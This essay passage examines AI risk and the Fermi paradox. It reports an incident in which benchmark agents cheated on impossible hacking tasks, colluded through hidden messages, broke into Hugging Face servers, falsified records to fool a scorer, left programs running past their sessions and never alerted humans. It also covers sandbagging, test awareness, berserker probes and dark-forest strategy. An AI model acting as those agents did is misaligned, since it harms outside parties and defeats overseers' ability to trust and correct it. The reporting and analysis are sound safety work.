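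That judgement covers models released up to October 2025, and models have improved a lot since. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's online summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down. An AI that can't protect its copies will not expand far, because people can delete them faster than they multiply.

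### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

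About 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave each other messages. They left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

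Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could do. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and 198 of its tasks have not been solved by any model. These are 22% of all the tasks, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

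Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the text.

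METR used an AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
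| Another agent had given it the job | 25 |
| To reset the program it was meant to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's and OpenAI's accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since nearly all the agents sought both. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution.

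Like GPT-4o in Thorstad's test, the agents could see what was wrong with a harmful plan. Most understood that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Cooperation between copies

The agents cooperated far more than their tasks required. One of them assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and those agents in turn delegated parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. METR found very few explicit trades, and it did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

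OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which models learned to work together through an official tool. Some then learned to communicate through improvised channels when the tool wasn't available, and training rewarded them for it. The agents were also nearly all copies of the same model with the same kind of problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies, with different goals, would cooperate.

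The attack counts against relying on copies of a model to report each other. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person and none in which it tried to. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. If each of the 700 attackers had decided independently, with even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, about seven would have done so.

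The agents were not secretive, but OpenAI was still slow to detect the attack on Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced it to agents leaving each other messages, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice related suspicious activity until 19 July.

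### Deceiving the scorer and deceiving people

The agents were often deceptive, but mainly towards the automated scorer. Of the agents whose transcripts METR studied, at least 20% were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions, or about 50% under a looser definition. Around 7% inserted false entries. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people. In the clearest examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious uploads on Hugging Face. In their reasoning, which OpenAI could read, the agents wrote openly about cheating, whereas an AI preparing a treacherous turn would have hidden its plans from OpenAI above all.

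Some caution is necessary because METR needed an AI to read most of the material and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but wasn't confident that its investigators would have noticed. They spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined.

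Other researchers have looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. But when it searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests, it found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose. If the search catches every case and the transcripts are independent, such reasoning is unlikely to occur in more than about one in 900 transcripts. If it catches only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as about one in 90. The search could also have missed models that sandbagged without writing down their reasons.

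### Models that recognise tests

Good test results are less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that advanced models can tell tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless until people start using it.

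Safety ratings are hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested, as with OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays more reliably within what people have authorised. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But in September 2026 Transformer reported that Astra mentions much more often than Sol that it is being tested. Apollo, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its own tests less useful. OpenAI also acknowledges that awareness of testing limits what its results show.

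Suppose Sol misbehaves in 2% of cases and never notices a test. If Astra misbehaves in 1% of cases whether or not it notices a test, it really does misbehave half as often as Sol. But Astra would also score 1% if it misbehaved in 2% of real cases, recognised half of the tests and behaved perfectly in those. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart from the simulation's results unless they know how often Astra recognised it as a test. OpenAI based the simulation on its own internal tasks, which should make it harder to recognise than an invented story, but Astra may still have recognised it some of the time.

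Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated because they knew they had to satisfy a scorer. A model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test rewards, so it may cheat if it expects a high score for solving a task, but take care to behave well if it expects people to examine its character.

Researchers can often tell which of these is happening by reading the model's reasoning, but Astra writes less of it down than earlier models did. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told people he was "deeply worried" by this, because the company has no good substitute for reading what its models think. If the agents in July had written down as little, METR would have found it much harder to work out why they attacked.

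### How far the developers' ratings can reassure us

OpenAI regards the July attack as an unusual case that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other models astray. It later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, models became more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems outside their task.

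This suggests that fairly simple measures can prevent a lot of misbehaviour. But a rate 100 times lower produces just as many incidents if 100 times as many agents face similar situations. Customers' tasks are usually less likely to provoke misbehaviour than an impossible hacking test, which should lower the number of incidents, but some customers will give agents much more access than OpenAI meant to give its agents in July.

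The harm also depends on what a model can do when it misbehaves. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws. On one test with 20 recent flaws, Astra found two others that were previously unknown and used them in an attack. A model with a better alignment score can therefore still pose a greater total risk. If Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage is 50% higher.

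The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents besides the one in July, across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents have also escaped closed environments to cheat on tasks. These incidents are mostly evidence about cheating, and we can't tell how common it is without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

### Harm to people

There is much less evidence about whether present AIs would hurt people to get what they want. The July agents were willing to use strangers' passwords and break into a company, both of which are harmful. But some set limits, and one decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the agent that wanted to send the email complied.

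These limits were rather arbitrary, since the agent that vetoed the email had found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face's servers. Still, they suggest that the agents cared at least a little about something besides their score. This is some support for Christiano's view that training on human writing leaves AIs with a little concern for people. The support is weak because the concern rarely changed what the agents did, and nobody knows whether a stronger temptation would have overridden it. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

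Researchers can look for more serious harm by putting models into artificial situations, but the results are hard to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. VentureBeat notes that most of the scenarios were edge cases. Anthropic's Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, but this measures ability, and a model may be able to sabotage a task without being inclined to do so.

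A common objection to such experiments is that they are contrived. If a story gives a model a goal, an enemy and one obvious way to hurt him, the model may continue the story as human writers usually would, which wouldn't show that it wants to hurt anyone. To find out whether a model has a settled aim, researchers would have to change the story. If the model stops doing harm when they change the characters' names or offer an equally effective harmless alternative, it was probably responding to the scenario. The case for a settled aim is much stronger if the model keeps seeking the same harmful result in many unrelated situations.

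The objection weakens conclusions about motives more than conclusions about danger, because a model that is only playing a villain can still do real damage if it has real tools. It is also less convincing for the July attack, where nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents and the impossible tasks were an accident. But OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, so they may have been more likely to break into other computers than agents doing ordinary office work.

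### Persistence and the wish to expand

The July attack is good evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence. The agents had narrow, finite goals, but they sought passwords, computers and allies because these seemed useful, though nobody had told them to. One agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers, without saying what for.

This doesn't mean the agents wanted to expand. Unlike the AI that has already made its 32 paperclips, an agent with an impossible task has little to lose by taking risks. If cheating gives it a 10% chance of passing, it does better to cheat when it has no chance of passing honestly, but not when it has an 80% chance. This would explain why the unsolved tasks came up so much more often. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join in the longer it let them work.

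An agent that wanted resources without limit would presumably keep acquiring them even when its task was easy or after it had passed. It would also try hard to survive. Some of the July agents instead sacrificed their own chances in order to help others, which suggests that they valued survival mostly as a means to an end. But an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so we can't tell what the agents would have done with their stolen access if they had passed and kept running.

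Most of the July agents deceived only to get a better score, so they were not schemers in Carlsmith's sense. However, some left programs running to send information to the others after their own run had ended, though they knew they would never see the result. This looks like a small example of the longer-term goals that a schemer needs, but it may have been only a habit from training on teamwork.

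The way the behaviour developed is more worrying than these agents' aims. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that the model had increasingly probed parts of its surroundings that it was supposed to leave alone. The probing had sometimes helped it finish a task, and training had then rewarded the probing. This supports the earlier argument that developers select for persistence, and shows that they can reward other behaviour along with it without noticing.

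Whether an AI wants to expand also matters less if people give it a task with no natural end. An agent that has to pass one test can stop when it passes, but one that has to earn as much money as possible for a company could always use more computers, even if it didn't value them for their own sake. With enough persistence and ability, it might spread about as far as an AI that wanted to expand from the start.

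## Destroying other civilisations or hiding from them

An AI that expanded far enough might come across other civilisations. It could destroy them, hide from them or leave them alone, and they would have the same choices. Destruction and hiding are also the basis of two well-known explanations for why we have detected no other civilisations. According to the berserker hypothesis, self-replicating machines have killed all the others, while under the dark forest hypothesis, the others are hiding because they are afraid of being killed.

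### Machines that destroy life

The berserkers come from the novelist Fred Saberhagen, who published his first story about them in 1963. In his stories, a species called the Builders makes self-replicating war machines to exterminate an enemy. The machines succeed and then kill the Builders, who had either set up no safeguards or lost them in a malfunction. The machines then cross the galaxy, destroying all the life they find.

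In *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin (1983) treated "deadly probes" as a serious explanation of the Fermi paradox. If one civilisation in 10,000 were paranoid or hated strangers, and filled the galaxy with probes that attack anyone who discovers radio, no other civilisation would survive long enough for us to hear it.

This explanation does well on the universality test, because a single hostile civilisation is enough. If each civilisation independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one of 10,000 is hostile is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 50,000 civilisations, it is over 99%.

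However, the hostile civilisation also has to spread first. If one civilisation in 10,000 sends out killers and one in 100 expands peacefully, the peaceful expanders outnumber the hostile ones by 100 to one. The first civilisation to fill the galaxy would then probably be peaceful, and we should see it. The hypothesis therefore holds only if hostile civilisations are common among those that expand, even if they are rare overall.

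A civilisation could build such machines as weapons or to guard against future rivals. They could also arise by accident, if harmless probes changed over many generations of copying. In the 1982 exchange of letters to which Ornstein contributed, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines. He suggested that their motivations might change, and that one might even return to destroy its makers' biosphere.

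Machines that hunt life seem more likely to be designed than to arise through random changes in self-copying probes. Most random changes would break a probe, and a changed probe would become common only if the change helped it make copies. A probe that gets its materials from asteroids gains little from killing everything on a planet, but it might gain much more from consuming other probes.

### Probes that eat other probes

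In another letter in the same exchange, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some probes would cannibalise others, because a finished probe is a richer source of parts than rock. If these probes consumed nearly all the others, this could explain why we see none.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea on a simulated network of 500 stars, using equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of ordinary probes around a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, they change at the rates

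dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP.

The population of ordinary probes, R, grows at rate b but slows as it approaches K, the most that local resources can support. Predators, whose population is P, eat the ordinary probes at a rate set by a, multiply at a rate that depends on e and the amount of prey, and die off at rate m. In one of Forgan's examples, b is 0.6 per million years, K is 20, a is 1.333, and e and m are both 1. Both populations stop changing when R = m/e = 1 and P = (b/a)(1 − R/K) ≈ 0.43.

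Each star then has about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators, compared with 20,000 ordinary probes if there were no predators. The predators remove 95% of their prey but can't eliminate the rest, because they starve when prey becomes scarce. Forgan concludes that predators would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain the silence. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticises some of his assumptions but agrees that predators cannot resolve the paradox.

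*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives another, simpler reason. The original probes are already spreading outwards at full speed when the first predator appears, and predators have to stop to copy themselves, so they never overtake the frontier. Probes that mutated to destroy civilisations would have the same problem, since their harmless relatives would already be ahead of them and visible.

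### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

The danger of mutation was part of a larger dispute about whether anyone would build such probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in a 1983 paper, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarises. They argued that replicators spreading unchecked would by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, which we would notice, and that they would also endanger their makers. Sagan and Newman concluded that any civilisation able to build them would see that this was suicidal and decide not to.

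They assumed much faster replication than Tipler did. The amount of material used also depends greatly on when the copying stops. Tipler's probe has a payload of about 1,000 tonnes. One for each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would weigh 10¹⁷ kg in total, about as much as an asteroid 45 km across. It takes 37 doublings to make that many probes, but about 116 to turn all the galaxy's stars into probes. Machines that stopped after 37 doublings could visit every star without using up anything important to us.

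A prudent civilisation might therefore limit how many times its probes can replicate. Ellery's *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten until a cell can no longer divide. When the count ran out, the probe's memory would degrade. Ellery estimates that probes could settle the galaxy in 24 generations.

Some probes might escape their copying limit, as cancer cells do. If the counter failed in one copy in a billion, about a hundred out of 100 billion probes could copy themselves forever. With three independent safeguards that each failed once in a million copies, the chance of even one such probe would fall to about one in ten million. Ellery agrees that several layers of protection would be necessary and says nobody has explored them yet. Making the safeguards independent would be the hard part, because a single design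 error could defeat all three.

Tipler's side also argues that prudence would have to be universal. Forgan doubts that a ban could hold across the galaxy, because civilisations are not unified and a few individuals could eventually build a probe illegally. Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost $3 billion to $30 billion, which several private citizens could afford today. A reader of Centauri Dreams added that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, yet people built tens of thousands of them.

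Benford suggested a compromise in which wise societies keep their machines within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light years) of home. The galaxy could hold thousands of such regions with little overlap. But this compromise also requires everyone to obey the rule.

Sagan and Newman's argument is even weaker if civilisations tend to lose control of their AIs, because the caution of the civilisations that built them would then no longer matter. A misaligned AI might itself be cautious, since its copies could become its rivals. But it could test the copies for longer before launching them, as discussed earlier, rather than never launching any.

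### The dark forest

The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, in which every civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through a forest at night. The idea predates the novel. In *re: low profile*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bishop (1996) quotes Hanson as saying that many of the best science fiction writers already liked the possibility of abundant life "all trying to play dead".

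The argument has four premises. First, survival is every civilisation's top priority, and because civilisations grow while the supply of matter doesn't, they may eventually threaten each other. Second, no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions. Third, technology can advance so suddenly that a harmless neighbour may soon become a deadly one. Fourth, destroying a neighbour takes few resources. It seems to follow that a civilisation should attack any other it finds, and hide so that no other attacks it.

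The premise about intentions can hold even when both civilisations are peaceful. Suppose we are peaceful and correctly believe that our neighbours are too. They may still attack if they don't know that we are peaceful or that we trust them. If they live fifty light years away, exchanging a question and an answer takes a century, and the answer might be a lie.

### When to strike, hide or ignore

A simple game shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. Two civilisations, A and B, live near each other. Each can strike anyone it finds, hide, or ignore others and live openly. Living openly in peace has a payoff of 100. Hiding reduces a civilisation's payoff by 20, because it requires giving up industry that others could see, but nobody finds a civilisation that hides. A strike reduces the attacker's payoff by 4 and always destroys the target. If both plan to strike, each has an even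 chance of finding the other first. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's policy | B strikes | B hides | B ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 48 | 100 | 96 |
| Hide | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ignore | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If each is sure that the other will ignore it, both do best to live openly. Caring about survival is therefore not enough to produce a dark forest. But suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B strikes, and that otherwise B ignores others. A can then expect

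- 96 − 48p if it strikes,
- 80 if it hides,
- 100 − 100p if it ignores B.

A should ignore B if p is below about 8%, strike if p is between 8% and 33%, and hide if p is higher. Strong suspicion favours hiding because B is then quite likely to find A first.

If every civilisation only hid, the silence would not last. Any civilisation that came out of hiding would gain 20, since nobody would attack it. The silence can last only if some of the hidden civilisations are ready to attack any that appear, as Liu's hunters are.

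Striking is also A's best policy only if A gives up very little to do it. When p is 20%, hiding and ignoring B are both worth 80, and a strike is worth 0.9 × (100 − s), where s is the amount A gives up. That is more than 80 only if s is below about 11. If s is higher, striking is not the best policy at any value of p, and A should ignore B when p is below 20% and hide when it is above.

### Whether strikes would be cheap

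Two premises of the dark forest work against each other. Suppose a hunter sees a young civilisation a hundred light years away and fires a projectile at nearly the speed of light. The light it saw was a century old, and the projectile takes another century to arrive, so the target has had 200 years to develop. If the projectile travels at a tenth of light speed, the target has had 1,100 years. If technology advances so suddenly that the hunter must strike at once, the target may have settled other stars before the projectile hits.

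A strike might also reveal the striker, because the path of a projectile points back towards its source and other hunters may be watching. The danger grows with the number of hunters. A one-in-eight chance that somebody traces the attack and destroys the attacker would lower the expected payoff by about 12, which alone is enough to make striking a bad policy in the game.

A probe already waiting in the target's planetary system would avoid most of these problems. It would detect new technology within hours, and it could push an asteroid towards the planet so that the impact looked natural. But the hunter would first have to send a probe to every system that might produce a rival, which is what the berserker hypothesis describes.

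### Whether an AI would make a better hunter

An AI could be better suited than a biological civilisation to destroying other civilisations or hiding from them. Either policy has to stay the same for hundreds of millions of years, and as Hart observed about the Vegans, descendants may not keep their ancestors' policies. An AI that could check its copies' software might be better at keeping its policy unchanged. If it were patient and had no rivals, it would also lose very little by leaving a probe in an asteroid belt for a million years.

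A misaligned AI might also have a stronger motive to destroy other civilisations. If it had killed its makers to stop them from building a rival, it would have the same reason to kill aliens who might build one. Humanity went from the first radio broadcasts to advanced AI in little more than a century, so an AI worried about rivals might conclude that detecting a civilisation's radio signals left it little time to act.

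An AI with the means to guard the whole galaxy would probably do more than guard it. Hanson accepts that someone might send out predatory probes but finds it harder to see why the probes would not also settle the systems they visited. If they did, we should see their own industry. Predatory probes would explain the silence only if the AI behind them were worried enough about rivals to put machines around every star, yet content to leave the stars unused. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips and feared for their safety might behave this way, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not.

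AIs might also find it easier to trust each other. If they could inspect each other's programs, they would not have to guess at each other's intentions. But an AI many light years away could send a false copy of its program, so the inspection would need a trusted machine at that AI's location.

Hiding would be difficult for any AI that took over the Earth, because the planet gave away its position long ago.

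### Two billion years of oxygen

Oxygen has been present in the Earth's atmosphere for over two billion years. Together with other gases, it is a fairly good sign of life, and a large enough telescope could detect it from other stars. Probes at 1% of light speed can cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Life on Earth has survived even though berserkers could have made that trip 200 times since the oxygen appeared.

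Our survival is strong evidence against machines that sterilise every living planet in our galaxy. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) used game theory to analyse deadly probes in *Hunters in the dark*. They concluded that if even slowly replicating probes could destroy civilisations elsewhere, they would very likely have destroyed us already.

Our survival is some evidence against the existence of thorough berserkers, even though we could only ever have found ourselves on a planet that the machines had missed. If they existed, hardly any planets like ours would be left for anyone to live on. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they weren't trying to hit him.

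A better defence is that the machines attack only technological civilisations. Our survival since the invention of radio is only weak evidence against this version. People have sent out powerful television and radar signals for about ninety years. A berserker d light years away would detect them after d years and, travelling at a tenth of light speed, would need another 10d years to reach us. It would be here by now only if 11d were less than 90, which means that it started from within about eight light years, where there are only a handful of stars.

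However, it is hard to see why a berserker would wait for a planet's inhabitants to invent radio before attacking. For two billion years it could have dropped an asteroid on the Earth without meeting resistance. Once the inhabitants have radio, it has perhaps a few centuries to destroy them before they spread to other stars. Waiting makes sense only if a probe is already in the solar system and certain to win, or if whoever sent it has some reason to spare simpler life. The same question arises for the dark forest. If strikes require few resources and technology advances suddenly, a cautious hunter should destroy planets with life long before anyone on them builds a transmitter.

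### Spreading out instead of hiding

The dark forest hypothesis explains why we have detected no aliens only if every detectable civilisation hides or is destroyed. Fear of attack gives civilisations with very different cultures the same reason to hide, and hunters would destroy those that didn't. This makes the hypothesis more plausible than one in which all aliens happen to avoid contact. But young civilisations reveal their presence before they know of the danger, as we did, so hunters would have to destroy every one of them before it spreads.

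A civilisation that has spread is much harder to kill. Suppose hunters destroy any given settled system with a probability of 1% per century. If a civilisation stays in one system, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting 100,000 years is about one in 23,000. Now suppose each settled system founds a new one every thousand years on average, which is ten times the rate at which hunters destroy them. In the standard mathematical model of such growth, the chance that the whole civilisation eventually dies out is

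(rate of destruction / rate of founding)ⁿ = (1/10)ⁿ,

where n is the number of systems it has at the start. That is 10% for one system and one in ten billion for ten.

A civilisation in a single system would have to hide so well that its risk of destruction was about one in ten trillion per century to be this safe for even 100,000 years. Spreading out therefore looks much safer if attacks are independent. They might not be, because hunters who found one colony could follow its signals or ships to the others.

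Colonists could reduce that danger by hiding as they expand. In *low profile*, a message from the same 1996 mailing-list discussion, Hanson imagines a civilisation that realises its early radio signals may attract berserkers. Some of its people would want to leave as fast as possible, settle elsewhere and send no signals home that an enemy could pick up. An AI could do this more easily than people, because it doesn't need a habitable planet and could live around a dim star or in a cloud of comets.

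A civilisation could fill a galaxy with quiet colonies without our noticing. But once it had settled so many systems that no attack could destroy it, it would have much less reason to hide. A dark forest can therefore last only if no civilisation ever spreads that widely.

### Spreading by radio

An AI might also spread without sending any machines. Alexey Turchin has described how it could broadcast a radio message containing instructions for building a computer and a program to run on it. If aliens built the computer and ran the program, the program would be a copy of the AI, which could take over their civilisation and send the message on. The message would travel at the speed of light, wouldn't have to slow down and could go to many stars at once. It would reach a galaxy a million light years away 250,000 years before a probe travelling at 80% of light speed.

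Most civilisations would presumably be wary of running a program from strangers, but a desperate one might do it. Christiano argues that people who expected their own AI to kill them would have little to lose. If the senders were also victims of a misaligned AI, the receivers would be no worse off, but if the senders had solved alignment, their AI might save the receivers.

The plan's main weakness is that it depends on other civilisations. A probe can settle an empty planetary system, but a radio message does nothing unless it reaches a civilisation that has the right technology, is listening in the right direction and follows the instructions. If civilisations are rare, the plan would work at very few stars. It also can't explain the silence, because an AI that spread this way would want to be heard by as many civilisations as possible.

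## AI as an explanation of why no aliens are seen

AI could explain why we see no aliens even if there are no hunters or berserkers. It might destroy the civilisations that build it, or make them so quiet that we don't notice them. Unless civilisations have always been rare, either explanation has to apply to nearly all of them.

### Civilisations that last two hundred years

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) assumes that other technical civilisations arise in our galaxy and that they all invent AI early on. The danger begins before any AI is superintelligent. Rival groups build AI into their weapons, which react faster than anyone can intervene, and a small conflict grows into a nuclear war. A civilisation that survives this stage may build a superintelligence that sees no point in supporting creatures who need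 so much energy and space. It could kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

A civilisation that had settled several planets might survive an AI disaster on one of them, because the others could learn from it. It could also test dangerous AIs at remote outposts. But Garrett, an astronomer, expects AI to develop much faster than space travel. Superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. He concludes that almost all technical civilisations collapse after roughly 100 to 200 years.

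Settling other planets would protect humanity better against war than against superintelligence. A colony on Mars could survive a nuclear war on Earth, but a superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth could build rockets and reach the colony.

To work out how many civilisations we could hear, Garrett uses the Drake equation:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L.

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending radio signals at any one time. R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of planets that develop life, then intelligence, then radio technology. L is the number of years a civilisation keeps transmitting.

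Astronomers know the first three terms fairly well, and Garrett takes their product to be about 0.1. He uses an optimistic 0.1 for the product of the next three, so

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L.

This means one new civilisation appears every century. If civilisations last 200 years, about two are transmitting at any time, or about one if they last 100 years. Large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at once, so we would probably miss them.

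This could explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why nobody has come here. Hart's question concerns every civilisation that has ever existed, because one that expanded long ago should have left something behind even if it no longer transmits. If one civilisation arose every century, there would have been 50 million over five billion years. For at least an even chance that none of them expanded, each could have no more than about a 1 in 72 million chance of expanding.

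Garrett's claim is much weaker. He writes that "almost all" civilisations collapse, and he describes a threshold that stops "most life" from reaching space in an article for the general public, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (The Conversation). If AI destroyed 99.99% of 50 million civilisations, 5,000 would remain. A few survivors would also change his answer about radio. If one civilisation in a thousand kept transmitting for a billion years and the rest for 200 years, the average would be about a million years and N about 10,000.

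If life or intelligence is rare, the filter needs to have stopped fewer civilisations to explain why we see none. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the three uncertain terms. If their product is one in a hundred million, only about five civilisations have arisen in five billion years, and AI could quite easily have stopped all five. But in that case the rarity of life already explains most of the silence, and AI adds little to the explanation.

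### The missing machines

The main objection to Garrett's explanation is that an AI able to kill its makers should also be able to spread through the galaxy, where we could see its work. We would still have to explain why we see no such AIs. Garrett says that machines would be especially well suited to space exploration, even on long and harsh journeys between the stars. He treats the lack of visible industry around other stars as further evidence of a filter, but if the filter is a superintelligence that outlives its makers, we should expect to see such industry.

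De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, uses two linked Drake equations, one for biological civilisations and one for AIs. Not every civilisation will manage to build an AI that can communicate between stars, but such AIs may last much longer than biological civilisations. He assumes a median lifetime of 1,000 years for biological civilisations and a million years for AIs, then draws a value for each term at random from a wide range and repeats this 100,000 times. He also tries a median of 100 million years for AIs.

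| Median life of AIs | At least one detectable AI in the galaxy | Only biological civilisations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| 100 million years | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

The longer AIs last, the less likely an empty galaxy becomes, so an AI that kills its makers and survives them can make the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. The probability of an empty galaxy also depends heavily on how easily life begins. With much more pessimistic assumptions about that, De Visscher finds an empty galaxy about 95% of the time.

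Garrett's explanation could hold despite the objection if the AI is lost along with its makers, stops working once they are gone, or has no long-term goals.

An AI would die with its makers if it caused their destruction before it could look after itself. The nuclear war Garrett describes might do this by destroying the factories and power stations the AI needs. This explanation is more plausible if AIs depend on their makers for a long time, and Lee's view is that they could do so for decades. But the war must also leave nobody able to rebuild civilisation. If survivors take 10,000 years to rebuild, and each new civilisation has a 10% chance of avoiding the same fate, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds in 20 attempts, which take 200,000 years.

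An AI could also outlive its makers but want nothing from the rest of the galaxy. For example, its goal might be a high number in a register that it has learned to change. If every advanced AI eventually learned to do this, AIs from very different civilisations would have the same reason to stay at home, which would help the explanation pass the universality test. However, such an AI might still want more resources to protect the register. Each civilisation may also build many AIs before it falls. If 50 million civilisations each built a hundred, the explanation would require all five billion AIs to be content with what they could get at home.

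### Machines that stop when their makers die out

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations die out because they have too few children, and that their machines then stop. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan expects the average to settle at about 1.35. He projects that the world's population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to ten million around 2550 and drop below 10,000 soon after the year 3000.

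He thinks aliens would follow the same path. Any species that builds a civilisation has probably reached the top of its food chain, so it doesn't need many offspring to replace those that predators eat. It would learn to keep its young alive and to prevent pregnancy, and as it grew richer it would find things to do other than raise children.

Dougan recognises that such a species would build machines to replace its missing workers, and he asks why we don't see those machines colonising the galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop when nobody needs them. But part of his evidence is that if machines became conscious, we would see them spreading through space, and we don't. His argument is therefore partly circular, because he uses the absence of visible machines to show that machines stop, and then uses that to explain the absence.

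Machines may not need consciousness to spread. A tool can keep following its last instruction after its owner dies, and a probe instructed to copy itself does not need feelings to do so. On Dougan's timetable, humanity's population would also take about five centuries to fall to ten million, which seems long enough to launch such a probe.

Low birth rates would also have to affect every community. A group of 10,000 people that kept growing by 1% a year would number about 210 million after a thousand years. Dougan points out that no advanced economy has reversed a falling birth rate, but this is evidence about whole countries, not every small group inside them.

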